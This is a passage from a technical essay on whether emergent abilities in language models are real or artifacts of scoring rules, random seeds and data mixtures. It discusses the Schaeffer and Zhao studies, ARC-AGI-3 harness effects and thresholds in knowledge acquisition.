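The argument is different for multiple-choice questions, which are usually scored by giving a point if the right option has the highest probability. Suppose there are two options and the right one's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.48 and then to 0.52. The score stays at 0 for the first step and jumps to 1 on the second, while the Brier score, in this case the squared distance between that probability and 1, falls steadily from 0.36 to 0.27 and then to 0.23. But a benchmark averages over many questions. If they cross the threshold at different model sizes,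 the average rises gradually even though the score on each question jumps. The average jumps sharply only if many questions cross at nearly the same size, and we would still need to explain why they do.

### What happened when researchers changed the score

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four public GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. Given two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased, but the number of edits needed to correct the same outputs fell smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also dropped roughly geometrically with answer length, as expected from $p^k$.

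These results are good evidence that the small models already had some of the skill. They are weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth throughout, because the last two models differ in size by a factor of 26 and the results would not show a fast change between them.

For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues worked mostly from published scores. Possible jumps appeared under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules. Two rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps in a list that Wei had labelled by hand. The strength of this evidence depends on how many BIG-bench tasks used those two rules. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore the outputs of only one model family, LaMDA. When they applied the Brier score to tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jumps disappeared.

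Schaeffer and colleagues do not report how many jumps survived a change of score, so the share that rescoring would not remove is unknown. Zhao and colleagues write that 8% of the most abrupt BIG-bench datasets remain emergent, and they attribute the figure to Schaeffer and colleagues. But the corresponding 92% counts jumps that appeared under two scoring rules, and nobody rescored most of those jumps.

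"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes experiments that created jumps on purpose. Small networks were trained to compress and rebuild photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the score was the number of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, it jumped abruptly at a certain network size for some cutoffs. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same pattern when they earned a point only for getting several characters in a row right. This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not which published jumps were produced that way.

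Chance can also produce apparent jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about ten model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although these figures multiply to 88,000. Even with 88,000 curves, if one in 10,000 looked like a jump by accident, there would be about nine.

### What the argument leaves open

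Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA jumped, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving while accuracy was still at chance. Yet on the three tasks where the model wrote out its answer, the loss curve also bent where the score rose sharply. When they tried several scores that give partial credit, the jumps remained. This second check is only partly reassuring, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that two of those scores, BLEU and ROUGE, themselves change sharply. BLEU, for example, can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because the answer contains no run of four words.

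On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers at first rose together as model size increased, because larger models gave fewer extremely low probabilities. They separated only around the scale at which accuracy rose. So the early improvement in loss did not mean that the models were getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The same problem affects the Brier score. Suppose a model answers two-option questions by assigning a probability of 0.9 to an option picked at random. Its average Brier score is 0.41. A model that assigns 0.5 to each option also performs at chance, but it scores 0.25. The Brier score can therefore fall smoothly because a model has become less overconfident, without any gain in accuracy, which makes the LaMDA result harder to interpret.

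A later test of the same scores showed, in contrast, that continuous scores do not always remove the flat stretch. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined checkpoints on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. When plotted against pretraining loss, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which are both continuous, began to improve at about the same point as accuracy. A bend from flat to rising is still not necessarily a jump, since the rise after it can be gradual.

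Another reply is that exact match is the right measure for some practical purposes. Someone who asks for the sum of two long numbers has little use for an answer with nine correct digits out of ten. For that person, the ability does arrive quickly, even if the chance of getting each digit right rose slowly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether such an ability should still count as emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that emergent abilities are impossible, and they knew of no research on whether human judgements of quality also have thresholds. In October 2026, a textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treated the suddenness as contested.

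Much of the dispute goes away once we separate the question of when a model starts to succeed at a whole task from the question of whether it switched between two states. The first question matters to users and to anyone worried about a dangerous skill, and a smooth loss curve helps them only if it lets them predict when success will begin. The basin reading depends on the second, because a useful ability can arrive suddenly without any such switch. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the objection that scoring can create apparent jumps, and looks for abrupt changes using continuous measures taken inside the model.

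### How to run the check

The check requires the model's probabilities, not just its final answers. For every question, the researcher saves the probability of each token in the correct answer, given the correct tokens before it. For multiple-choice questions, the researcher also saves the probabilities for the wrong options.

The first score to compute is the average per-token loss on the answers alone, since the surrounding text would dominate the average. Multiplying the saved token probabilities gives the model's chance of producing the whole answer, without assuming that the tokens are equally difficult. If this product stays tiny while the loss falls steadily, the scoring rule explains the flat stretch. The researcher can then look for a bend in the loss itself. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the right and wrong options is more informative than the loss on the right one.

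An average can still hide a sudden change in one part of the task. For example, a model computing a ten-digit sum might give the correct digit a probability of 0.99 in nine positions, but only 0.01 in the tenth, which depends on a carry it has not learned. Its average loss is 0.47 per digit, and its chance of a fully correct answer is 0.9%. A model that is mediocre at every digit, giving each correct one a probability of 0.625, has the same two scores, so neither score shows that the first model lacks only one operation.

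To tell such cases apart, Zhao and colleagues use the loss on the worst token of each answer, averaged over the test set:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\max_{i}\; L_i(x)$$

$L_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of answer $x$, and $|X|$ is the number of answers. In the example, the first model scores 4.6 and the second 0.47. The token with the highest loss may differ between models, but the score has no threshold, so a small change in the token losses can only produce a small change in the maximum. If the score jumps, some token's loss has jumped. Zhao and colleagues found that small models trained to add still fell into two clusters when scored this way.

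The researcher next needs to test several model sizes within the suspected jump, because a curve through only two sizes, such as 7 and 70 billion weights, can't show whether the skill arrived suddenly or gradually. If the jump happened within one training run, the researcher needs closely spaced checkpoints instead. The test also needs enough questions to detect the low scores of the weakest models. It takes about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer from a model with a true score of 0.1%.

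Finally, the researcher plots all the scores against the same axis, because plotting only one would let them choose a smooth curve as easily as a steep one.

| Exact match | Average loss on the answers | Worst-token loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Falls steadily | Falls steadily | The scoring rule made the jump |
| Jumps | Falls fairly steadily | Drops abruptly | One step of the task changed quickly, and the average hid it |
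| Jumps | Drops abruptly | Drops abruptly | The model's predictions changed quickly, whether or not there was a barrier |

### A jump in public scores in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to work out, is a recent example. When it was released in March 2026, the best frontier score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the paper *ARC-AGI-3* by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. The foundation's July page on Claude Opus 5 lists a score of 30.16%, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. On a plot, these scores look like a capability appearing within six months.

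The scoring rule tends to produce steep curves. The Decoder explains that a player's score on each level is capped at 1.0, with no bonus for beating the human reference, and that later levels carry more weight. In a made-up game, a model must solve six levels in order, with weights from one to six. If it has a 20% chance of solving each level it reaches, its expected score is 1.5%. The expected score rises to 9% at a 50% chance, 40% at 80% and 64% at 90%. Real models may not have improved in this way, but a series like the one from March to September could occur without any skill appearing suddenly.

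The harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, makes an even larger difference. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

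OpenAI had already noticed this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. The Decoder reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and condensed older context, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. These changes involved no training, so the weights cannot have moved to another basin.

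TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, and the choice of harness alone does not explain it.

Over the same period, a broader measure rose steadily. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Its September 2026 data insight puts growth at the frontier at 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra reached 167, according to Epoch AI's page on the model from the same month. GPT-5 had reached 150 thirteen months earlier, so the pace had hardly changed. But a steady index does not rule out a sudden change in one skill, just as an average loss can hide a missing carry.

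Rescoring these results could not show that a model moved from one basin to another. The three record scores on ARC-AGI-3 belong to separate models from two companies, which have not disclosed the models' sizes or training data. Outsiders do not have the checkpoints, so they cannot follow a skill through training or look for a barrier between basins. They also have only one finished model of each kind, so they cannot tell how often repeating the same training would produce a model with the skill.

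## Repeating the training run with different random seeds

If 30% of training runs at some model size produce a skill, a researcher who trains only one model of that size has a 70% chance of not seeing it. With ten runs using different seeds, the chance that none produces the skill falls to $0.7^{10}$, about 3%. A single run per size can therefore be a poor guide to what models of that size can do.

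Training only one model at each size can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose the share of successful runs rises evenly over five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single step from failure to success, with every smaller model failing and every larger one succeeding. The step will most often fall just before or just after the middle size, even though the success rate rises no faster there than elsewhere.

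Ten seeds are usually enough to show whether success is possible, but too few to measure accurately how often it happens. According to *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026), a success rate from ten seeds is uncertain by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points in either direction. For example, if three of ten runs succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 60%. With 200 seeds, the uncertainty around a 30% success rate shrinks to about six points.

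Runs with the same seed can also end differently. Ootani trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights on small arithmetic problems, then repeated the runs with a different number of processor threads. This changes only the order in which the computer adds up rounded numbers, but it flipped the outcome of 49 out of 300 runs. The overall share of successes did not detectably change, although earlier single runs had suggested that the thread count decided whether grokking happened. In a network this small, the share of successes is more repeatable than the outcome of any one seed.

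### Addition and counting with hundreds of seeds

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, with 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition problems had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. To make addition learnable, the models wrote each sum backwards and received markers showing which digits belonged together. In the counting task, a model saw two numbers and had to write every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had lengths up to 30, and test sequences had length 60. To do well on either test, a model had to learn a procedure that also worked on problems longer than those it had trained on.

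The addition experiments varied the number of layers from one to twelve, with eight attention heads in each, and separately varied the number of heads from one to twelve in a six-layer model. At many of these sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one of failed runs and one of runs that solved a large share of the longer problems.

When scores fall into two clusters, the average can change slightly while the mode, the most common score, changes a lot. Suppose failed runs score 0% and successful ones 90%. If the share of successes grows from 45% to 55%, the average rises from about 41% to 50%, but the mode jumps from 0% to 90%. A single run usually scores near the mode. In Zhao and colleagues' addition results, the mode jumped at a certain model size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, except between two and three layers.

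Zhao and colleagues also looked at how each seed performed across model sizes. In the counting task, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve of all 250 and seed 205 the smoothest, with the same data and settings. These two seeds are the extremes, so their curves differ more than those of most pairs. They also note that the starting weights a seed produces for a small model have no meaningful relation to those it produces for a large one. The curve for seed 93 is therefore a series of unrelated draws, as are the usual plots with one model per size.

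The two clusters appeared abruptly as model size increased. At the smallest sizes every run failed on the longer sums, and highly successful runs appeared once the models had three layers or two heads. To locate this change, Zhao and colleagues measured how far the distribution of scores at each size was from that at the largest size. The distance dropped sharply at those two points and changed more slowly afterwards. They interpret the drop as marking the minimum capacity the skill requires, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

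This interpretation is plausible, but 200 failures in a row only show that the success rate is probably below 1.5% for runs of 30,000 steps. The exact threshold is also uncertain, because the split reportedly first appears at three layers, but an appendix lists two layers among the depths with the clearest split. The counting task provides more direct evidence for a capacity limit. One-layer models of every width tested did almost perfectly at the training lengths, but none could count further.

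A model below such a limit has no better state to reach, so it is not meta-stable. Above the limit, the tilted track would produce the gradual rise in successes if larger models crossed sooner and every run stopped at the same step. But larger models need not always succeed more often. In four-layer models trained to count, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the layers became wider. Among the runs that scored above 50%, accuracy kept rising with width, so the average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded. A researcher with only a few runs per size could easily have concluded that the wider models were less capable.

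### Checking that there are two clusters

The addition runs still split into two clusters under the worst-token loss. Unlike exact-match scoring, this loss has no threshold that could produce the clusters by itself. The runs also split when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct token. The failed counting runs were more spread out, but they still formed a visible broad bump in the most clearly divided case, where about a quarter of the runs failed.

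The second score is a useful check because even a continuous score can create two clusters if it is steep enough. Suppose the log-odds that many runs give to a correct token follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation three. Converted to probabilities, 23% of the runs fall below 0.1 and another 23% above 0.9, while only about 5% fall between 0.45 and 0.55. The same runs therefore form one cluster in log-odds but two in probability. Clusters are more convincing when they appear on several scales.

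Judging clusters by eye is also risky, since random samples can look clustered by chance. Hartigan's dip test is more objective. It uses the cumulative curve, which shows the share of runs at or below each score. If the distribution has a single peak, this curve gets steadily steeper up to the peak and steadily flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve of that shape. The p-value is the chance that a sample of the same size from a single-peaked distribution, normally the uniform one, would have a dip at least as large.

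For two tight clusters, the dip is half the share of runs in the smaller cluster. An even split gives 0.25, the largest possible value, while a cluster with 5% of the runs gives only 0.025. With 80 runs, chance alone often produces a larger dip than that, so the test can easily miss a rare success or failure. When the test does reject a single peak, it doesn't show how many clusters there are or what caused them.

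### Pretrained models with a new last layer

Because training hundreds of larger language models from scratch would have been very expensive, Zhao and colleagues took two open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained all the weights on mixtures of news text and training questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, although an appendix gives only 20 seeds per mixture for the larger model.

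The smaller model's results depended strongly on the share of MMLU questions:

| Share of MMLU questions | Accuracy of the 80 runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All at about 25% or above |

Runs near 0% scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because they failed to give answers in the required format. The clusters differ mostly in whether a model relearned to reply with one of the four options, which also explains most of any jump from 0% to 25% in this experiment. Runs above 25% had also recovered some knowledge, but none of the mixtures restored the original model's full performance.

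At the 10% mixture, the loss on MMLU also formed more than one cluster, and the dip test gave a p-value below 0.001. At 5%, the loss separated the low-scoring runs into groups that accuracy had not distinguished. By contrast, the training loss over the whole mixture had a single smooth and nearly symmetrical peak across the 80 seeds. So the failed runs predicted text about as well as the others but lacked one particular behaviour.

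The 1.5B model showed similar clusters at lower shares of MMLU, and at 10% all its runs scored at about chance level or better. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size. But they trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so the extra training may explain some of the difference.

Replacing one layer also preserves most of what the model learned in pretraining. All 80 runs began with the same lower layers, which already contained whatever the model knew about the 57 subjects. The experiment therefore measures how much chance affects relearning a lost output format. The effect could be quite different when a model first learns a skill during pretraining.

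### Two rules for forming a question

Zhao and colleagues did train models from scratch in a third experiment, on English question formation, with 80 seeds per setting. The grammatical rule for turning "The dog that doesn't bark does run" into a question is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Does the dog that doesn't bark run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't the dog that bark does run?" Every question in the training data fits both rules. The test uses only sentences where the rules give different results, so a model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 100% and one that always follows the simpler rule scores 0%.

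The models were also trained to copy statements, which could hint at which rule to use. Statements in which a clause separates the subject from its verb favour the grammatical rule, and those with extra clauses at the end favour the simpler one. When the first kind made up 10% of the copied statements, the average test score jumped from near zero to about 80%. At that proportion, some seeds scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copied statements favoured the grammatical rule, some seeds ended at 0%.

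Model size had a different effect here than in addition. When 90% of the statements favoured the grammatical rule, three-layer models formed one group at around 70%, while six-layer models split into two, with most at 100% and some at 0%. The dip test confirmed that the six-layer models' loss was not single-peaked. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the smaller models could not learn either rule consistently.

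A model that scores 0% on the test has still learned a rule that correctly answers every training question, and the training loss for that rule may be almost the same as for the grammatical rule. If the two losses are equal, neither solution is meta-stable, because a state can be meta-stable only if a better one exists. One solution counts as a success and the other as a failure only on the test, which was not used in training.

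An earlier study of the same task found that many runs don't settle on either rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained 50 seeds on each of several mixtures and tested each model every 2,000 steps. They measured how unsteady a run was by the average change in accuracy between neighbouring checkpoints:

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} |Acc_t - Acc_{t-1}|$$

The measure can distinguish a single lasting jump from repeated swings. Over 300,000 steps, with about 150 checkpoints, a run that switches once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a value of only 0.7 percentage points, while one that swings by 20 points at every checkpoint has a value of 20.

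All the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%. The unstable runs often ended in between, and they were most common when the two kinds of copied statement were more evenly mixed. Qin and colleagues write that the scores are clearly bimodal only without the unstable runs. Zhao and colleagues don't mention excluding any runs, but they trained for twice as many steps, which may have given more runs time to settle.

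The unstable runs are hard to explain with a simple picture of two hollows. A marble that hops between hollows over a low hump still spends most of its time near the bottom of one or the other, so it should rarely be between them at any given moment. Final scores in the middle suggest that these models were applying a mixture of the two rules, or different rules to different sentences.

The training curves also show that a score of 0% is not always final. On the original data, every run scored 0% on the test soon after its training loss levelled off. Many runs later switched from the simpler rule to the grammatical one, some with large swings in their scores along the way. A run that still scores 0% at the end might also switch if it were trained for longer, or it might never switch.

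### How often full pretraining runs differ

Ordinary pretraining seems to vary less across seeds than these experiments do. The largest public set of repeated runs is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine new seeds to the original run at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each of the ten runs per size took 143,000 steps on a 300-billion-token collection of English text, and the seeds changed both the starting weights and the composition of the batches.

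Performance was broadly consistent across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size and found only two, both with 410 million weights. Both had spikes in their training loss followed by sudden drops in performance. Statistics of their weights became abnormal long before their scores did. These runs broke down during training, which is different from remaining in a state that lacks a skill.

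This search for outliers would miss the kind of split Zhao and colleagues describe. If five of ten runs score 0% and five score 100%, every run is exactly one standard deviation from the average, so none counts as an outlier. If the runs form two tight clusters, the rule can't flag any of them once three or more of the ten fail. The search also covered only four benchmarks, and models of every size beat chance on all of them, so it left out tasks that these models had yet to learn.

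Average accuracy also hides differences in the answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 by the end of training, which means that two models agree on about 63% of the questions if they use four options equally often. The same runs sometimes diverge on single skills too. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that some of the smallest models never learned a simple repetition task, while all ten did at the two largest sizes.

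Results from other pretraining runs point the same way, with some exceptions:

| Source | Runs | What varied between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) | 5 models with 300 million weights | Loss, with a standard deviation of about 0.008 |
| *Physics of Language Models* (2025) | 8 models with 1.3 billion weights | Several benchmark scores, by a lot; text prediction much less |
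| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) | 3 models with 3 billion weights | Average benchmark score, from 54.0 to 54.5; a grammar test, by 1.6 points |

Researchers train with fewer seeds as models get larger, and three seeds are too few to reliably show that some runs learn a skill while others don't. If a skill appears in 30% of runs, it will be absent from all three about a third of the time.

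An ordinary training recipe can also fail more often than the Pythia runs did. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), five of eight seeds of one language model reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. These three are too far apart to look like a common second state, even though sorting the runs into passes and failures would show two groups.

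### What two clusters leave undecided

Two clusters on a continuous score are good evidence that the average of a few runs can mislead, and that the jump in a single-run curve may come from chance. Zhao and colleagues' plain-language summary likewise describes the switch as not really sudden, because the chance of learning the skill grew gradually with size. That is true across runs, but an individual model can still change quickly during its own training, and the final scores don't show how it reached them.

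We would expect clusters if the failed runs are in a meta-stable state and the successful ones have escaped it. We would also expect them if both states were permanent and the starting weights decided which one a run reached, or if every run were progressing toward success but training stopped before some succeeded.

The last possibility is realistic. In one of Ootani's settings, all ten seeds eventually grokked, but the sharp rise in accuracy came anywhere between about epoch 320 and epoch 760. If training had stopped at epoch 500, some runs would have been near perfect and others near chance. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports something similar near the boundary where grokking becomes possible. Whether a network there grokked within 150,000 steps could depend on chance.

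If escape over a barrier is memoryless, the standard deviation of those waiting times equals their mean. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, the standard deviation was typically 8% of the mean and at most 18%, over ten settings with five seeds each. This looks much more like a slow process with a fairly regular duration than a rare escape. But five seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, and leaving out runs that miss the deadline would make it look too small.

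Researchers need to continue the failed runs to tell the three explanations apart. Suppose that 30 of 100 runs have succeeded when training first stops, and that training then resumes with the same step size and data. The calculation below assumes that the slow runs' arrival times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18% of the mean.

| Total training time | Memoryless escape | Slow runs stopped early | Two permanent states |
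|---|---|---|---|
| Original length | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.5 times as long | 41 | 98 | 30 |
| Twice as long | 51 | all | 30 |
| Five times as long | 83 | all | 30 |

A modest extension is therefore enough to recognise slow runs. Distinguishing a meta-stable state from a permanent one takes longer, because a state with a very long waiting time looks permanent until a run leaves it. Even so, if 20 failed runs all remained stuck for another full training length, that would be strong evidence against the escape rate in the table. At that rate, such a result would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

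Zhao and colleagues steadily lowered the step size in all their experiments, so continuing a run with the final, very small step would leave almost any model where it was. The continuation should start from a checkpoint saved before the step size had fallen far, and keep the step size constant from there. Training several copies of one failed checkpoint, each with the data in a new order, would show whether a model can leave that state or whether some starting points never lead to success.

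Repeating the continuation with smaller batches, which add noise, would then help to distinguish a barrier from a saddle. Some of the successful runs should also be continued, since a model that falls back to failure can't have reached a permanent state. Finding out whether a rise in loss separates the two clusters requires measuring the loss along paths between their weights.

Zhao and colleagues compared finished runs and did not report continuing the failed ones, though their models are small enough that this would take little compute. An addition run takes at most six hours on a single A100 GPU, so continuing 20 failed runs for another full length would take at most about 120 GPU-hours.

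## Looking for thresholds in model size and data mixture

Small transformers below a minimum depth and width never learn to add long numbers, whatever the random seed. A model with more than enough capacity to store a set of facts can still fail to learn them because of what else is in its training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a mix of invented biographies and web text. Models below a certain size learned almost none of the biographies, and larger models also learned almost none when the share of biographies was too low.

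Without the web text, the amount a model stores grows steadily with its size. Allen-Zhu and Li found in a 2024 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* that a fully trained transformer stores about two bits of knowledge per weight, so a model twice as large holds twice as many facts. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also finds that storage grows linearly with model size, using data with no statistical structure.

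### Invented people in web text

Each invented person has a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all drawn at random. There are 33,600 possible dates and 100 to 300 possible values for each other attribute, so a biography holds about 46 bits of information beyond the name. The main set of 320,000 biographies holds about 15 million bits. At two bits per weight, a model with 70 million weights could store more than nine times that amount.

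The order and wording of the sentences change each time a biography appears. The test gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and the model has to produce the exact value. Random guessing scores 0.44%.

Gu and colleagues used the Pythia architecture at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and took most of the training text from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages. In the experiments on size, they trained models of up to 410 million weights on 32 billion tokens, with biographies making up 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the text. At each mixing ratio, recall of the biographies stayed near zero up to some model size and then rose quickly to above 60%. Smaller models could learn the biographies when the mixture contained more of them.

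They then kept the size fixed and varied the mixing ratio. For the 70M model they used three seeds per ratio:

| Mixing ratio | Mean recall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 7.3% | 2.8 points |
| 0.35 | 27.5% | 2.8 points |
| 0.40 | 40.4% | 3.1 points |
| 0.45 | 58.1% | 3.1 points |

Recall starts to rise at a fairly clear point but then climbs gradually. Results also vary little between seeds. If one run in three had learned most of the biographies and the other two none, the standard deviation at a mean of 27.5% would have been around 40 points.

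The 410M model, trained on 1.28 million biographies, gave a steeper curve. It recalled almost nothing at ratios up to 0.3 and about 80% at 0.4, with no ratio tested in between. Gu and colleagues saw similar thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, though those runs were short and used at most 20,000 biographies. They explain that they couldn't repeat every experiment with several seeds because training takes so much compute, with one 410M run taking 256 GPU-hours.

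The steepest change came from an experiment in which they kept the ratio at 0.2 and removed some of the 1.28 million biographies, so that the remaining ones appeared more often. The reported scores seem to cover all 1.28 million people, since recall never exceeds the share that was kept. Dividing by that share gives a rough estimate of recall for the people the model did see:

| Biographies kept | Reported recall | Estimated recall of those kept |
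|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 23.5% | 94% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% | 71% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% | 2% |

When 11% more biographies were added to the set of 720,000, the model learned almost none of what it would have learned from the smaller set. A model may therefore learn more facts from a smaller collection, which is an odd but useful lesson for anyone preparing training data.

Gu and colleagues also saw these thresholds in validation loss, which has no cutoff, so the scoring rule did not create them. They found thresholds for skills as well as stored facts. In another experiment, they took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced the documents containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Accuracy again stayed low until the model was large enough or the share of mathematical text was high enough. One model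 reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 5% of the possible problems, so it must have learned a procedure. Finding the largest of 30 numbers gave similar thresholds, and the 70M model reached 60% accuracy on that task after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples.

### More training below the threshold

At a low mixing ratio the model sees each biography less often, so it might just need longer training. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained the 70M model at a ratio of 0.2 on 512 billion tokens, sixteen times the usual amount. It saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. The 410M model, trained four times as long at the same ratio, saw each of its biographies about 200 times and did no better. Yet a 410M model had learned most of the set of 720,000 biographies after seeing each one fewer than 100 times.

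They also measured how long the 70M model took to reach 40% recall at different ratios. Above a ratio of 0.4, the number of steps grew in proportion to $1/r$, where $r$ is the mixing ratio, as we would expect if the model only needed a fixed number of exposures. Below 0.4 it grew much faster. An exponential curve fitted to ratios of 0.3 and above was

$$T = e^{-0.255 + 1.514/r}$$

and Gu and colleagues report that the actual time at 0.25 was more than twice what this curve predicts. They describe the growth as exponential or even superexponential.

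The claim of superexponential growth is shaky because it depends on that one ratio, and the numbers are hard to reconcile. At a ratio of 0.4 the formula gives 34, which fits the 32 billion tokens at which the 70M model reached about 40% recall, so $T$ seems to be in billions of tokens. At 0.25 the formula gives about 330, and more than twice that is over 660 billion tokens, but these runs were supposed to stop at 256 billion. The failure at 512 billion tokens still shows that the time grows much faster than $1/r$.

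### Dividing a fixed capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by treating the model as a knapsack with limited capacity. Each bit of information the model stores about the biographies or the web text lowers its loss on that data. The best model uses each bit of capacity where it lowers the total loss most.

Suppose the model has capacity $M$ and uses $m$ of it for biographies, which contain $H$ bits in total. Each fact appears with frequency $p$ within the biographies. Suppose also that the loss on web text falls as a power law in the capacity left for it. Leaving out constants, the total loss is

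$$L(m) = r\,p\,(H-m) + (1-r)\,A\,(M-m)^{-\alpha}, \qquad 0 \le m \le H$$

A bit spent on biographies always saves $rp$. A bit spent on web text saves $(1-r)A\alpha(M-m)^{-\alpha-1}$, which is a lot when the model is small and has yet to learn common patterns, and less as the model grows. The two are equal when the capacity spent on web text is

$$M_0 = \left(\frac{(1-r)A\alpha}{r\,p}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

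A model with less capacity than $M_0$ does best to ignore the biographies altogether, even if they would easily fit. Solving for the mixing ratio at which $M_0$ equals the model's capacity gives

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{A\alpha}{p\,M^{1+\alpha}}$$

When $r$ is small, the critical ratio is therefore roughly proportional to $1/(p\,M^{1+\alpha})$. Fitting the loss on FineWeb-Edu gave $\alpha = 0.283$, so a model ten times as large should be able to learn facts that are roughly 19 times as rare.

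To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared with different frequencies, and recorded for each model size the frequency at which recall first fell below 80%. The threshold frequency fell with size as a power law with exponent 1.152, compared with the predicted 1.283. With the measured exponent, a tenfold increase in size brings in facts 14 times as rare. Gu and colleagues found a similar trend in open models tested on questions from Wikidata, with page views standing in for how often a fact appears. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also links factual recall to model size and the frequency of the topic. (Whether such a power law can forecast a jump is a separate question.)

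The formula works less well across the two main experiments. The 70M model began to learn its 320,000 biographies at a mixing ratio of about 0.25, where $r/(1-r)$ is 1/3. The 410M model is 5.9 times as large, which should divide this value by about 9.7. But it had four times as many biographies, each appearing a quarter as often, which should multiply the value by four. The formula therefore predicts a threshold of 0.14, or a mixing ratio of 0.12, but in the experiment the 410M model still recalled almost nothing at a ratio of 0.3.

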